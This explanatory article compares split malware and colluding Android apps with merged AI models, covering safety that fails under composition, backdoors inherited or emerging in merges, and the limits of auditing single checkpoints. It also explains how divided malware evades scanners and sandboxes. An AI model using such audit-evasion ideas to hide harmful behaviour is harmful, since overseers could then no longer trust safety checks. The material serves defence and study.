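# Split malware and merged AI models as cases of harm that appears only in combination

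## Why safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole

Split malware is malicious software that arrives as several components, which look harmless individually and do damage only together. *Towards Automated Android App Collusion Detection* (Asăvoae, Blasco and colleagues, 2016) describes an example with two apps on Android, a phone operating system that requires an app to have permission for each sensitive action. A contacts app has permission to read the address book, and a weather app has permission to use the internet. Both permissions are normal for such apps, so a reviewer who looked at either app alone would have little reason to reject it. But the contacts app copies the address book into a settings store that the weather app can also read, and the weather app sends the copy to an attacker's server.

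A similar worry now applies to AI models. Merging uses arithmetic to combine the weights of several models, the numbers that determine how each one responds, into a new model without further training. The new model has not passed a safety audit, even if all the original models have.

### The general question

When two parts share a property, whether their combination also has it depends on the property and on how the parts are combined. If neither of two folders contains a video, a folder with the contents of both contains no video either. But if each folder is smaller than one gigabyte, the combined folder may not be. The phone apps show why the method of combination matters. Neither app can leak the address book by itself. The pair can't leak it either on a phone that keeps the apps strictly apart, but it can on a phone that gives them a shared store.

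Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts the question formally for AI systems built from modules. A system starts with a set of capabilities, and a list of rules determines which further capabilities become available. The closure of a set A, or cl(A), is everything obtainable from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Suppose that every rule has a single precondition, so that having u is enough to get v. Then

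cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B)

because every chain of rules starts from one capability, and that capability came from A or from B. Two safe sets always make a safe union. Now add one rule with two preconditions: u₁ and u₂ together give the forbidden capability f. The closure of {u₁} is {u₁} and the closure of {u₂} is {u₂}, so both sets are safe. The closure of {u₁, u₂} is {u₁, u₂, f}. On the phone, u₁ is reading the address book, u₂ is sending data out, and f is the leak.

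Logicians already know this effect from rule-based systems, and security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. Spera does not present it as new mathematics, but does measure how often joint preconditions, which make this effect possible, occur in practice. They appeared in 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of AI systems that use several tools. Most are presumably harmless, as when an itinerary needs both a flight and a hotel, so the figure measures the opportunity for such failures rather than their frequency.

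If a combination is safe and can do everything its parts could do, then the parts are safe too. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves this one-way implication for "skills", which are add-on packages of abilities for AI agents. Its definitions can also be used to count what a check of the parts leaves out. The capability space of a skill contains every ordered arrangement of one or more of its capabilities, so a skill with two capabilities has four arrangements: each capability alone, and the two in either order. Two such skills with no capabilities in common have four capabilities when combined, which gives 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 arrangements. Vetting the skills separately covers eight of these, because the other 56 exist only in the combination.

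*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a short proof that no list of approved agents can determine which pairs of AI agents are safe. Suppose there were a list such that a pair is safe exactly when both of its members are on it. Take agents α₁ and α₂ and partners β₁ and β₂, where α₁ is dangerous only with β₁, and α₂ only with β₂. The pair of α₁ and β₂ is safe, so both must be on the list. The pair of α₂ and β₁ is also safe, so they must be on it too. The list therefore includes both α₁ and β₁, which are unsafe together, and this contradicts the assumption.

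Testing every pair of components can also miss harmful combinations. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) examined updates to the software that surrounds an AI agent, three at a time. The experiment kept only triples for which the system was safe with no updates, with each update alone and with each pair. Some of these triples still produced a safety violation when all three updates were active. Ten components have 1,023 possible combinations, and each additional component roughly doubles that number.

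Safety engineers have long taken it for granted that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on their work to point out that accidents happen even when every component meets its specification, because a system's behaviour comes from how its components, including the people, interact.

Some ways of combining parts do preserve safety. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) proves that two separately verified program modules remain safe when joined, provided that their interfaces match. An interface is a formal statement of what a module may assume about whatever crosses the boundary, such as the type of a value. In the proof, each module's own guarantee holds while it runs, and when it hands over control, the interface ensures that the other module's assumptions hold. The two phone apps had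 permissions describing what each could do, but no interface describing what could pass between them.

### What malware analysts examine

The payload of a malicious program is the part that does the harm, for example by encrypting files for ransom or sending out passwords. A component is one separately delivered part, such as a file, a process or an app. In an ordinary infection, the whole payload is in one component, and analysts look for it there.

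The quickest way to find malware is by its signature, a pattern that identifies malware someone has already analysed. The signature may be a characteristic run of bytes or a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. Unfamiliar malware needs closer study. Static analysis means reading the code without running it, usually after a disassembler has turned machine code back into readable instructions. It can reveal abilities that a program never uses during a test, so malware authors scramble their code to make it hard to disassemble. Dynamic analysis means running the program under observation, normally in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the analyst can reset afterwards. This shows what the program does, unless it detects the sandbox or waits for some hours before acting. Analysts tend to alternate between the two methods, since odd behaviour in the sandbox can show them which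 part of the code to read.

All of these methods start from a sample, and a sample of split malware may contain only half of the attack. Static analysis of the weather app shows code that reads settings and sends data, which is normal for a weather app. If an analyst runs the app alone in a sandbox, there is no leak, because nothing has put an address book into the store.

Asăvoae and colleagues therefore define the harm at the level of the group. Under their definition, apps collude when at least two of them together carry out the actions of a known threat, each performs at least one of those actions, and they communicate while doing so. The threat can be theft of information, as with the address book. It can also be theft of money, where one app passes information to another that can send paid text messages, or misuse of a phone service, where an app that controls the service takes commands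 from another app.

Data can leak between apps without anyone planning it. Many developers build the same advertising library into their apps, and copies of the library in apps with different permissions could exchange data without the developers' knowledge. Collusion potential is the ability of a set of apps to carry out a known threat together over a shared channel, whether or not their developers intended it. In 2016 Asăvoae and colleagues knew of no colluding apps in circulation, though researchers documented some later.

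### What an audit of a model examines

A language model has billions of weights, and a checkpoint is a saved set of them. Developers usually start from an existing base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to give it a skill or a manner of responding. Fine-tuning also produces refusal, the model's habit of declining harmful requests. A LoRA adapter is a small file that stores a fine-tuning update as the product of two thin matrices and is used together with the base model's weights. *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adapters are small enough to be practical on phones and similar devices. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, such as an unusual phrase in the request.

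Auditors cannot read a model's weights as they would read code, so they mostly judge a checkpoint by its replies. They usually run a fixed-prompt test, which gives the model a set list of harmful requests once. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 400 requests from HarmBench, a public collection. Two other AI models judged each reply, and a reply counted as harmful only if both judged it harmful. Before any merging, the attack success rate (the share of requests that drew a harmful reply) was 17 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 20 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 48 per cent for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, all small open models. The researchers also labelled 100 replies by hand, and their labels matched the two judges' verdicts in 84 cases.

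Ma and colleagues argue that merged models need an adaptive test, in which the tester searches for inputs that work against the particular model. They argue this because refusal depends mainly on the first few words of a reply, and a fixed list of requests tests little beyond those words.

Either test examines one checkpoint. Once someone changes the weights, the result describes a model that is no longer in use. An adapter cannot be tested alone, because it does nothing without a base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports merges of four adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Mistral-7B only two adapters passed the audit, those for mathematics and general language tasks. Adapters for the same task can behave differently on different base models, and the paper recommends a fresh audit for each model family. The audit covered properties such as the declared base model and the size of the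 update, but there is no reason to think that safety results transfer between base models any better.

### Inheritance, dilution and emergence

A flaw in a checkpoint may persist in the merged model (inheritance) or fade (dilution). The merged model may also show a flaw that none of its components showed (emergence).

Ma and colleagues saw inheritance in their own merges. When an adaptive test easily broke a merged model, the base model often already had the weakness. As an example of dilution, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites work in which averaging the weights of several models removed a backdoor, even though the defenders knew nothing about the attack. Dilution is an exception to the rule that a safe whole implies safe parts, because that rule assumes the whole can do everything its parts could, and merging does not preserve everything.

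Averaging weakens safeguards as well as flaws. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its base model. As the base model's share of the weights grew, safety scores on a test for toxic text fell towards the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. One model's behaviour can also dominate a merge. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) combined a small model trained to recognise harmful prompts with one trained to refuse them, and the refusal behaviour overwrote the ability to recognise harmful prompts.

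Song and Zheng describe a beneficial case of emergence, in which a model merged from a Japanese language model and a mathematics model did very well at mathematical reasoning in Japanese, which neither parent could do. If abilities can appear this way, flaws presumably can too, and Song and Zheng warn that merged models may behave unsafely in ways their components did not. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) demonstrated that individually safe models can turn harmful once merged, at least when someone has arranged for this to happen.

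Only emergence closely matches split malware. As with the two phone apps, an auditor can examine each component thoroughly and find nothing, because the harm depends on what the component is later combined with. Inheritance is more like an infected file in a folder of clean ones, because the flaw is in one component and a good enough audit of that component would find it. With dilution, the whole is less harmful than the part was.

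In practice it can be hard to tell whether a flaw in a merged model emerged from the merge or was inherited from a component. A weak audit may miss a flaw in a component, which then seems new when it appears in the merged model. Anyone who reports emergence has to show that the tests of the components were strong.

### Why people merge models, and how often

Merging takes little compute. Many fine-tuned versions of the same base model are available online, and a person can combine the skills of two of them without a training run, often without seeing the training data. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the example of merging a model that can code with one that speaks Japanese to make a model that can code in Japanese. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the original models, whereas an ensemble has to run several models and pool their answers. Toolkits such as MergeKit let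 people merge models without knowing the algorithms. Companies also use merging. According to Song and Zheng, the developers of the model Kimi k1.5 used it to transfer long chains of reasoning into a model that reasons more briefly, and merged models have made up a notable part of the top entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

Ma and colleagues put the number of merged models at tens of thousands on public hubs, the websites where people share models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, catalogued 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, and found merges considerably rarer than other derivatives such as fine-tuned models. Together, the two figures suggest that merges are a few per cent of all models, though the figures come from different years.

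*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found merging about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. It also measured each language model's influence by how often people downloaded the models built on it, and found that merges had on average 30 per cent more influence than comparable unmerged models. A flaw in a popular merge can therefore spread to many other models.

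These counts all depend on what uploaders choose to record. In the *Atlas* survey, fewer than 30 per cent of the models on Hugging Face had a named parent. The totals leave out unlabelled merges, and anyone who downloads one cannot look up which components went into it.

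## How malicious programs have been divided into parts

The contacts app and the weather app divide an attack by permission. Other split malware divides the code itself, so that a scanner inspecting one file at a time finds too little to match a signature. Researchers have described three ways to run the divided code: a central process can gather the parts, the parts can run one after another, or they can all run at once.

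### Dividing the code

In the centralised form, one process finds the other files, assembles their contents in its own memory and runs the result. In *Metamorphic and Polymorphic Techniques for Obfuscation of K-ary Malicious Codes*, Harter (2020) credits this form to Ramilli and colleagues, and the sequential and parallel forms to Eric Filiol, a French researcher on computer viruses.

Filiol (2007), in *Formalisation and implementation aspects of K-ary (malicious) codes*, formally defined divided malware, and Gueguen (2010), in *Van Wijngaarden grammars, metamorphism and K-ary malwares*, restated the definition. A K-ary virus is a family of K files, some of which may not be programs, that together make up a virus and do the same harm as an ordinary one. The code is sequential if the parts act strictly one after another, and parallel if they run simultaneously. Earlier theory did not cover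 divided viruses because Fred Cohen, who founded the formal study of computer viruses in the 1980s, had treated a virus as a single sequence of symbols.

Filiol also sorted K-ary code by how much a defender learns from finding one part. In subclass A, every part refers to the others, so finding one exposes them all. In subclass B, no part refers to any other, so a defender who finds and removes one learns nothing about the rest, and the attacker can replace it. In subclass C, the references run in one direction. If each of five parts refers only to the next, an analyst who finds the third can trace the fourth and fifth but not the first two. The same subclasses apply to both sequential and parallel code, which makes six kinds.

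One advantage particular to parallel code is that the running processes can restore any part that security software deletes. A program can also combine forms. Harter and Rowe (2021), in *Testing Detection of K-Ary Code Obfuscated by Metamorphic and Polymorphic Techniques*, built a simulated keylogger, a program that records what a user types, to see whether they could detect it. The keylogger was mainly parallel but also used elements of the centralised form.

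### Dividing the permissions

Colluding apps are different because each one can be a complete and useful program. Android applies its permission rules to each app separately but also lets apps exchange data. Collusion therefore lets an attack evade both the permission rules and the reviewer.

*Wild Android collusions* (Blasco, Chen and colleagues, 2016) lists the channels that colluding apps can use to communicate. Some are ordinary features, such as the messages that Android calls intents, or storage that several apps can read. Others are covert channels, in which one app changes something that another can observe, such as the volume setting or the amount of free storage. Blasco and colleagues do not generally count communication through an outside server as collusion. This exclusion matters little, because an app that can reach a server could send the stolen data there itself.

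Apps can divide an attack between them without sharing private data. Blasco and colleagues give the example of ransomware in which one app encrypts the user's files and another takes the payment and decrypts them.

### What the theory proves about detection

Harter and Rowe report that Filiol proved the detection of K-ary code to be NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if there is a quick way to check a proposed solution. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. The standard example is deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some combination of true and false values for its variables. Checking one combination is easy, but 50 variables have more than a quadrillion combinations. The intuition for split malware is similar, since it is hard to pick out the right files but easy to confirm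 the harm once someone has found them and shown how they fit together.

The summary of Harter and Rowe's paper also calls the task of recognising which pieces belong together "provably impossible in general". This is a stronger claim than NP-completeness, and the two cannot both be true of the same problem, because an NP-complete problem can always be solved given enough time. They can both be true if they concern different versions of the problem, one with a limit on how long the programs may run and one without.

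Jacob, Filiol and Debar (2009) study the version without limits in *Formalization of malware through process calculi*. A process calculus is a notation for programs that run side by side and send each other messages over named channels. Jacob and colleagues adopted one because older models could hardly describe malware whose parts interact, and they name K-ary code as an obvious example. In their model, a computer offers services, such as copying, and resources, such as stored programs. A process counts as a virus if it can write its own definition into a resource and the infected resource can then do the same to another. Whether it can do this also depends on the computer, since many viruses rely on the system's copying service.

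Detecting self-replication is provably undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every process and every system. It becomes decidable if neither the process nor the system can create new channel names while running. The number of resources is then fixed, and an algorithm can work through the possibilities, though it needs a great deal of time and memory. But a computer restricted in this way could not create a new file.

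Jacob and colleagues also looked at prevention. They call a system safe from infection by a process if the system behaves the same after the process has run as it did before. Only writing to a resource can change it, so only tight isolation, which blocks every direct or indirect way of writing to a resource, can guarantee safety. They accept that such a computer would be of little use. As a compromise, they suggest access tokens, which would limit which programs can reach a resource or how many times they can use it. These limits would confine an infection but not rule it out.

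These proofs concern programs that copy themselves, which much split malware does not need to do. The contacts app and the weather app never replicate, so the undecidability theorem does not cover them. Isolation would still stop them, because it would prevent the contacts app from writing to the shared store.

*Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (Bueno, Compton and colleagues, 2013) examines how much such undecidability results matter in practice. It deals with unpacking, in which a program decompresses or decrypts a hidden payload and then runs it. This resembles the centralised form, except that the payload starts out in one file. The usual proof that detection is undecidable uses a program that simulates another program and unpacks its payload only if the simulated program finishes. A perfect detector of unpacking could then tell whether any given program ever finishes, which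 no algorithm can do.

The proof works only if programs may use unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. With limited memory, a program has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and loop. A detector can in principle wait for either, so the problem becomes decidable. With limited time, it becomes NP-complete, since anyone who has an input that triggers the unpacking can check it by running the program once. Bueno and colleagues warn that NP-complete "does not mean tractable", but they take encouragement from hardware verification, where engineers have worked for three decades on problems that are equally hard in theory.

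The theorems rule out a detector that is always right. How well an imperfect detector does on the malware that people actually write has to be measured. Cohen had already proved that detecting ordinary viruses is undecidable, and Bueno and colleagues cite a later proof that a bounded version of his problem is NP-complete. These results therefore do not show that dividing a program puts the detection problem in a harder complexity class.

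Splitting malware into parts gives the defender many more things to check. On a computer running 205 programs, a scanner that examines them one at a time makes 205 checks. If the malware could be any two of the programs, there are 20,910 possible pairs, and if it could be any five, there are about 2.9 billion possible groups. Harter and Rowe regard this as the main advantage of all the K-ary designs. They clustered programs by the statistical similarity of their code to avoid trying every group.

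### From the confused deputy to MoPlus

The idea that two harmless programs can do damage together is older than the smartphone. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The program at fault was a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a machine can run. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the steps. The compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, where it recorded each user's computing use. A new feature let users choose where the compiler would write debugging information. When a user chose the billing file, the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission to write to that file, which the compiler had.

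The compiler had authority from both the user and the system. It used the system's authority to carry out the user's request, and so damaged a billing file that the user had no permission to touch, although it had no instruction to damage the file. The same thing happens on Android when a careless developer leaves a protected function open to other apps and a malicious app without the permission calls it. Blasco and colleagues distinguish this from collusion, in which an app exposes the function on purpose. They add that the two are hard to tell apart because they leave the same traces on a phone.

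Blasco and colleagues cite Soundcomber as the first documented example of collusion. Schlegel, Zhang and colleagues (2011) built it as a demonstration. One app, which had permission to use the microphone, listened for calls to telephone banking services and picked out the digits the caller entered. A second app, which had permission to use the internet, sent the digits to a server. Earlier malware of this type had transmitted raw recordings, which took a lot of bandwidth and were easy to notice. According to Indiana University's page about the project, Soundcomber analysed the sound on the phone, so little data had to move and a covert channel could carry it. The researchers also proposed a defence against malware that uses a phone's sensors.

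After Soundcomber, most researchers studying collusion looked for the same pattern, in which an app that can read private data passes it to an app that can send it. The first case that Blasco and colleagues found in circulation did not fit this pattern. They examined how more than 50,000 apps used shared preferences, the files in which Android apps store their settings. Their analysis flagged some apps that could read other apps' files, and a manual review traced this behaviour to a software library called the MoPlus SDK. The library was in 5,056 app packages, which were versions of 20 apps, including the map and search apps of the Chinese company Baidu. The true number was probably higher.

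Security researchers had known since November 2015 that MoPlus contained a backdoor, a hidden means of remote control. An attacker could use it to obtain the phone's location, add entries to the contact list and, on phones whose owners had removed the system's restrictions, install apps silently. Nobody had noticed that the copies of the library cooperated. A library has the permissions of its host app, which the app's developer chooses, so some copies of MoPlus had too few permissions to do everything the payload could do. Each copy gave its host app a score, which was higher if, for example, the app could edit the contact list or had come with the phone's system software. It saved the score where the other copies could read it. The copies compared scores, and only the one in the most privileged app opened a server and took commands. Computer scientists call this leader election, a routine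 technique for networks of cooperating machines.

The apps exchanged only a number that described their own privileges, so a detector that tracked private data passing from one app to another would have found none.

MoPlus is an awkward example of split malware because every copy of the library contained the entire payload. Coordination strengthened the attack, but an analyst could have found the harmful code by taking apart a single app, and some had done so. The attack counts as collusion under Blasco and colleagues' definition, which covers any attack that apps carry out collaboratively. It fits less well under Asăvoae and colleagues' definition, which requires each app to perform at least one action of the threat, unless comparing scores counts as such an action. The case is good evidence that apps in circulation have coordinated an attack over a shared channel, but much weaker evidence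 that anyone has distributed apps that are harmless on their own.

### How common split malware is

Harter and Rowe wrote in 2021 that researchers had found few examples of K-ary malware outside laboratories. Earlier experiments had got K-ary programs past both static and dynamic detection, so ineffective designs do not explain the rarity.

One likely reason is that malware authors have easier options. Harter and Rowe cite an estimate that 80 per cent of malware uses a packer, a tool that compresses or scrambles a program so that its signature disappears. A packed program is still a single file, whereas split malware works only if all its parts arrive and survive. If each of five parts independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent. Colluding apps also work only if the same person installs all of them. MoPlus avoided this problem because its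 library was already inside several popular apps.

The count could also be low partly because of how people look for split malware. Security products mostly judge files one at a time, and an analyst would not normally keep and study a part that looks harmless. Blasco and colleagues found the cooperation in MoPlus because they were looking for an unusual channel, months after other researchers had reported the library as dangerous.

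Harter and Rowe think the technique may spread late, as ransomware did. Researchers described ransomware based on public-key encryption in 1996, and at least ten years passed before criminals used it. A technique can therefore go unused for years before it spreads, but many laboratory techniques never spread.

### What every form needs in order to work

Dividing a program adds work, because something must assemble or coordinate the parts, the parts need a communication channel, and at some point the whole program must exist or act.

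| Form | What assembles or coordinates | Channel | When the whole exists or acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | The gathering process | The files it reads | In that process's memory, after assembly |
| Sequential | Code that hands over to the next part | Whatever one part leaves for the next | Only over the full sequence |
| Parallel | Communication code in each process | Messages between processes | While the processes run together |
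| Colluding apps | Code in each app that sends or receives | Messages, shared storage or covert signals | When the last necessary app acts |

Each of these gives a defender something to look for. Coordinating code takes up space, and a useful signature can be as short as 16 bytes, so Harter and Rowe doubt that the sequential and parallel forms can easily hide this code. Parts are also likely to resemble each other if they have related functions or if one author wrote them with the same tools. Code from subclass B, whose parts never refer to one another, offers fewer clues, but something must still start the parts and combine their results.

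A defender can watch a channel or close it. According to Blasco and colleagues, Android has prevented apps from reading each other's preference files since version 4.4, so the method MoPlus used should work only on older phones. They also suggest that app stores set rules for communication between apps and refuse apps that collude. But closing one channel leaves the others open, and covert channels are hard to close because they use features that ordinary apps need.

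The centralised form is the most exposed once it runs, because the complete code is in one process's memory at least some of the time, and a scanner can search for it there. Sequential code may never be complete in any one place, so a monitor can catch it only by keeping a record of what earlier parts did and connecting that with what the current part is doing. For the two phone apps, the monitor would have to record that the data came from the address book.

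## Finding colluding apps from a summary of each app

*Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming* (Blasco, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a search of 50,174 Android apps for sets that could collude. A collection of n apps contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so this one contained about 1.26 billion, as well as about 21 trillion groups of three. A tool called APKCombiner can join two apps into one package, which lets analysts examine the pair with software meant for single apps. Joining takes three minutes on average, so joining every pair would take about 7,200 years, not including the analysis.

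A tool can avoid this by analysing each app once, storing a short summary of it, and searching the summaries for dangerous combinations. Reading an app's code is the slow step, and this method does it 50,174 times, once per app, instead of 1.26 billion times, once per pair. On an ordinary desktop computer, Blasco and colleagues needed about four seconds to summarise an app with 9.5 megabytes of code. Even if every app took that long, summarising the whole collection would take less than three days. Searching for an app's possible partners then took at most about a fifth of a second. When a new app is added, only that app needs summarising.

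### What the summary contains

The summary is an access-send-receive signature. It records which protected resources an app can use, which channels it can send on and which it can receive on. The contacts app and the weather app would have these signatures:

| | Contacts app | Weather app |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Address book | Internet |
| Send | Shared settings store | None |
| Receive | None | Shared settings store |

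The software reads the permissions from the manifest, a file in which every Android app must declare them. To find the channels, it searches the code for calls that send messages or open settings files, then traces each call back to find the name of the message or file. If an app computes the name only while running, static analysis cannot recover it, so the signature instead records the chain of calls that produces the name.

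With these signatures, Blasco and colleagues can define collusion potential exactly. Let τ be a set of known threats, each of which is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩, such as reading the address book and then using the internet. A set S of at least two apps has collusion potential if its members can together carry out a sequence of actions that meets two conditions:

- The access actions in the sequence form a threat in τ, and every app in S performs at least one action of the sequence.
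- The send and receive actions connect all the apps in S, so that none is cut off from the others.

Sending and receiving count as actions, so an app that does nothing except pass data along can belong to a colluding set.

### A rule for information theft

The search runs in Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Some rules translate permissions into broad abilities. In Android 4.3, for example, 35 permissions gave access to sensitive information, 12 allowed an app to send information off the phone, and three allowed it to spend the user's money. Other rules combine the abilities of different apps. In slightly simplified notation, the rules for communication and information theft are

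communicate(A, B, c) ← send(A, c) ∧ receive(B, c)

theft(A, B) ← sensitive(A) ∧ outside(B) ∧ communicate(A, B, c)

where the arrow means "follows from" and ∧ means "and".

Let A be the contacts app, B the weather app and c the settings store. The contacts app can send on c and the weather app can receive on it, so they can communicate. The contacts app has access to the address book, so sensitive(A) is true, and the weather app has access to the internet, so outside(B) is true. All three conditions for theft hold, so the program reports the pair. If A is the weather app and B the contacts app, all three conditions fail.

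A harmless pair could have the same signatures. Suppose the contacts app writes only the user's choice of colour scheme to the store, and the weather app reads it so that the two apps match. The permissions and the channel have not changed, so the program reports this pair too. Someone still has to check whether the contacts app ever writes the address book to the store.

The program has similar rules for theft of money and misuse of phone services. Other rules follow chains of apps and keep a list of the apps already in each chain so that the search does not loop.

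### From eleven apps to 50,174

Blasco and colleagues had no collection of apps known to collude or known not to, so they wrote eleven apps for a first test. Nine belonged to three colluding groups: a pair that stole documents, four apps that carried out commands from a server, and a chain of three that passed the address book along and sent it out. The two harmless apps were a document viewer and an app that received text and sent it to a server. The program found all the colluding sets, including the chain. It also flagged eight cases in which apps were only sharing information, such as the document-searching app and the harmless viewer.

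Eleven apps are too few to estimate the error rate, and the same people wrote the apps and the rules. The test shows that the rules work as intended, but not how well they would detect malware written by other people.

The everyday channels that caused false alarms in the test would connect almost all the apps in a large collection. Up to 40 per cent of the 50,174 apps could read and write external storage, which apps share, and the software could not tell which files each one used. Blasco and colleagues therefore left external storage out of the search, which meant missing any collusion that relied on it.

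They also ignored 253 messages that only the operating system can generate, 693 that mostly go to well-known apps such as Facebook and Dropbox, and 208 for common tasks such as opening a document. Android usually asks the user which app should handle a common task, so an attacker could not be sure the intended app would get the data.

The collection came from the security company McAfee, which had labelled 13,805 of the apps malicious, 13,991 potentially unwanted and 22,378 clean. The search covered pairs and triples of apps that could leak the user's accounts, text messages or contacts. In each of the three groups, at least 70 per cent of the apps showed no collusion potential for these resources. The search is useful as a first filter, but it could leave as many as 15,000 apps for closer study. Nobody knows how many of those collude, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Many of the most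 common channels belonged to advertising libraries. The search also exposed the cooperation between copies of MoPlus.

Blasco and colleagues searched only for sets of up to three apps, partly because an attacker would struggle to get one person to install more. They also argue that larger colluding sets consist of smaller ones, which an analyst could combine, but this is not always true. If a chain of four apps has two in the middle that only forward data, no smaller set of the four can complete the theft.

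### Following the data with DIALDroid

Taint analysis can distinguish the stolen address book from the harmless colour scheme. It labels data that enters a program from a sensitive source, such as the call that reads the address book, and follows the label through the code. If the program copies a labelled value, or builds a longer text from it, the result gets the label too. The analysis reports a leak if labelled data reaches a sink, which is a call that can send data out of the program. In the colour scheme example, labelled data never reaches the settings store.

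Ordinary taint analysis examines one app, and the path of a stolen address book runs through two. DIALDroid, which Bosu, Liu and colleagues (2017) describe in *Collusive Data Leak and More*, finds the two halves of such a path separately and joins them in a database. It deals only with intents, Android's messages between apps. The procedure has four steps:

1. Extract each app's permissions, the messages it can send and the messages it accepts.
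2. Use taint analysis to look for paths from a sensitive source to an outgoing message, and for paths from an incoming message to an external sink.
3. Store the results in a database.
4. Search for cases in which one app can put sensitive data into a message that Android would deliver to another app, and check whether the second app can leak the data or lacks permission to have it.

An explicit intent names its recipient, so matching sender with receiver is easy. An implicit intent only describes a task, and Android compares the description with what each app has declared it will accept. The database queries reproduce this comparison. DIALDroid ignores messages whose contents the analysis cannot determine. It would be more cautious to assume that they could contain anything, but an earlier study had found that 95 per cent of the links produced by that assumption were impossible. Ignoring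 these messages may cause DIALDroid to miss a few real leaks.

Bosu and colleagues ran DIALDroid on 110,150 apps, of which 100,206 were popular apps from Google Play and the rest were known malware. Analysing the apps took 6,340 hours of computing time, about three and a half minutes each, and linking them took 82 minutes. The tool first tried a precise analysis and switched to a cruder one if that took more than five minutes. It failed to finish 5.7 per cent of the apps within its 20-minute limit, and some of those could be colluding.

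Linking was fast because only 3,372 apps, about 3 per cent, could put sensitive data into messages, while 32,855 could send received data on to an external sink. A leak needs one app of each kind, so there are at most about 111 million combinations to check, compared with six billion pairs in the whole collection. In a sample of 1,000 sending apps, Bosu and colleagues found that the apps' code allowed 21.8 million links to other apps, more than 99 per cent of which carried no sensitive data. They did not measure how often these links were used on people's phones.

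### How accurate DIALDroid is

Precision is the share of reported leaks that are real, and recall is the share of real leaks that a tool reports. On public benchmarks of small test apps, Bosu and colleagues report a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 91.2 per cent for DIALDroid. (Their counts, 22 leaks found and two missed, give a recall of 91.7 per cent.) A rival tool, COVERT, found 11 of the leaks and raised 323 false alarms. Another approach, which joined pairs of apps with APKCombiner and analysed each joined pair as one app, found only three leaks, mainly because APKCombiner failed to join most of the pairs.

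*Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?* (2018) independently tested six tools and compared them by F-measure, 2pr/(p + r), which is high only if precision p and recall r are both high. On the test cases in one benchmark that involved more than one app, DIALDroid scored 0.625, although its developers had reported 0.91. It was still the best of the six, and the runner-up scored 0.429. DIALDroid had particular trouble with implicit intents, which is a serious weakness because every suspicious link it had found between Google Play apps used an implicit intent.

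Bosu and colleagues found 16,712 pairs of Google Play apps in which one app could receive private data that it had no permission to read and then leak it. All of these pairs involved one of just 33 sending apps. In the full collection, about 97 per cent of the leaks ended in the phone's own log or in a settings file. Only 325 of the 16,712 pairs could leak data by internet or text message.

Bosu and colleagues also checked ten suspicious pairs by hand and found that five of the receiving apps had declared that they accepted data types their code could not handle. Such an app might crash or do nothing when the message arrived, so no data would leak. They found it extremely hard to tell whether the developers of the remaining apps were malicious or careless.

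Several of their examples used the everyday messages for sharing or viewing something, which Blasco and colleagues had filtered out. Both choices make sense for their purposes, because a message that makes the user choose a recipient is a poor channel for deliberate collusion but can still leak private data by accident.

### How much detail a summary needs

A signature that lists only permissions and channels takes little computation to check but raises many alarms. In *Identifying Mobile Inter-App Communication Risks*, Elish, Cai and colleagues (2020) studied 197 pairs of Google Play apps that communicated through explicit intents. They first applied permission-based rules, which flagged 152 of the pairs. One of these rules, close to the information-theft rule above, was that an app with access to contacts must not communicate with an app that has internet access.

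Their own rules also depended on whether a message carried sensitive data, whether the user had done something to trigger it, and what the receiving app did in response. These rules flagged 39 pairs. In 108 of the 152 pairs flagged on permissions alone, the messages neither carried sensitive data nor set off a critical operation such as writing to a file.

Those 108 warnings were probably false, but the study could not measure how many attacks either set of rules would miss, because nobody knows which of the 197 pairs collude, if any do. Extra detail can also make a detector miss collusion. DIALDroid would ignore MoPlus because its copies exchanged no private data, but the coarser search by Blasco and colleagues flagged the apps that contained it.

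Elish and colleagues also found ten cases in which an app's communication was harmless with some partners and risky with others. Any verdict on such an app by itself would be wrong for some of its partners.

### Channels and threats outside the list

A search of summaries can find only what the summaries record. Blasco and colleagues list sockets, which are network connections that a phone can make to itself, among the possible channels for collusion, but their signatures don't include sockets. According to *Bridges to Self* (2026), Facebook, Instagram and several apps from the Russian company Yandex used local sockets to receive identifiers from scripts on websites that people visited in their phone's browser. The companies could then connect a person's browsing with their account in the app. Girish, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Web-to-App Tracking via Localhost on Android*, point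 out that an app needs no permission to listen on the phone's local address, so a permission list doesn't reveal this channel.

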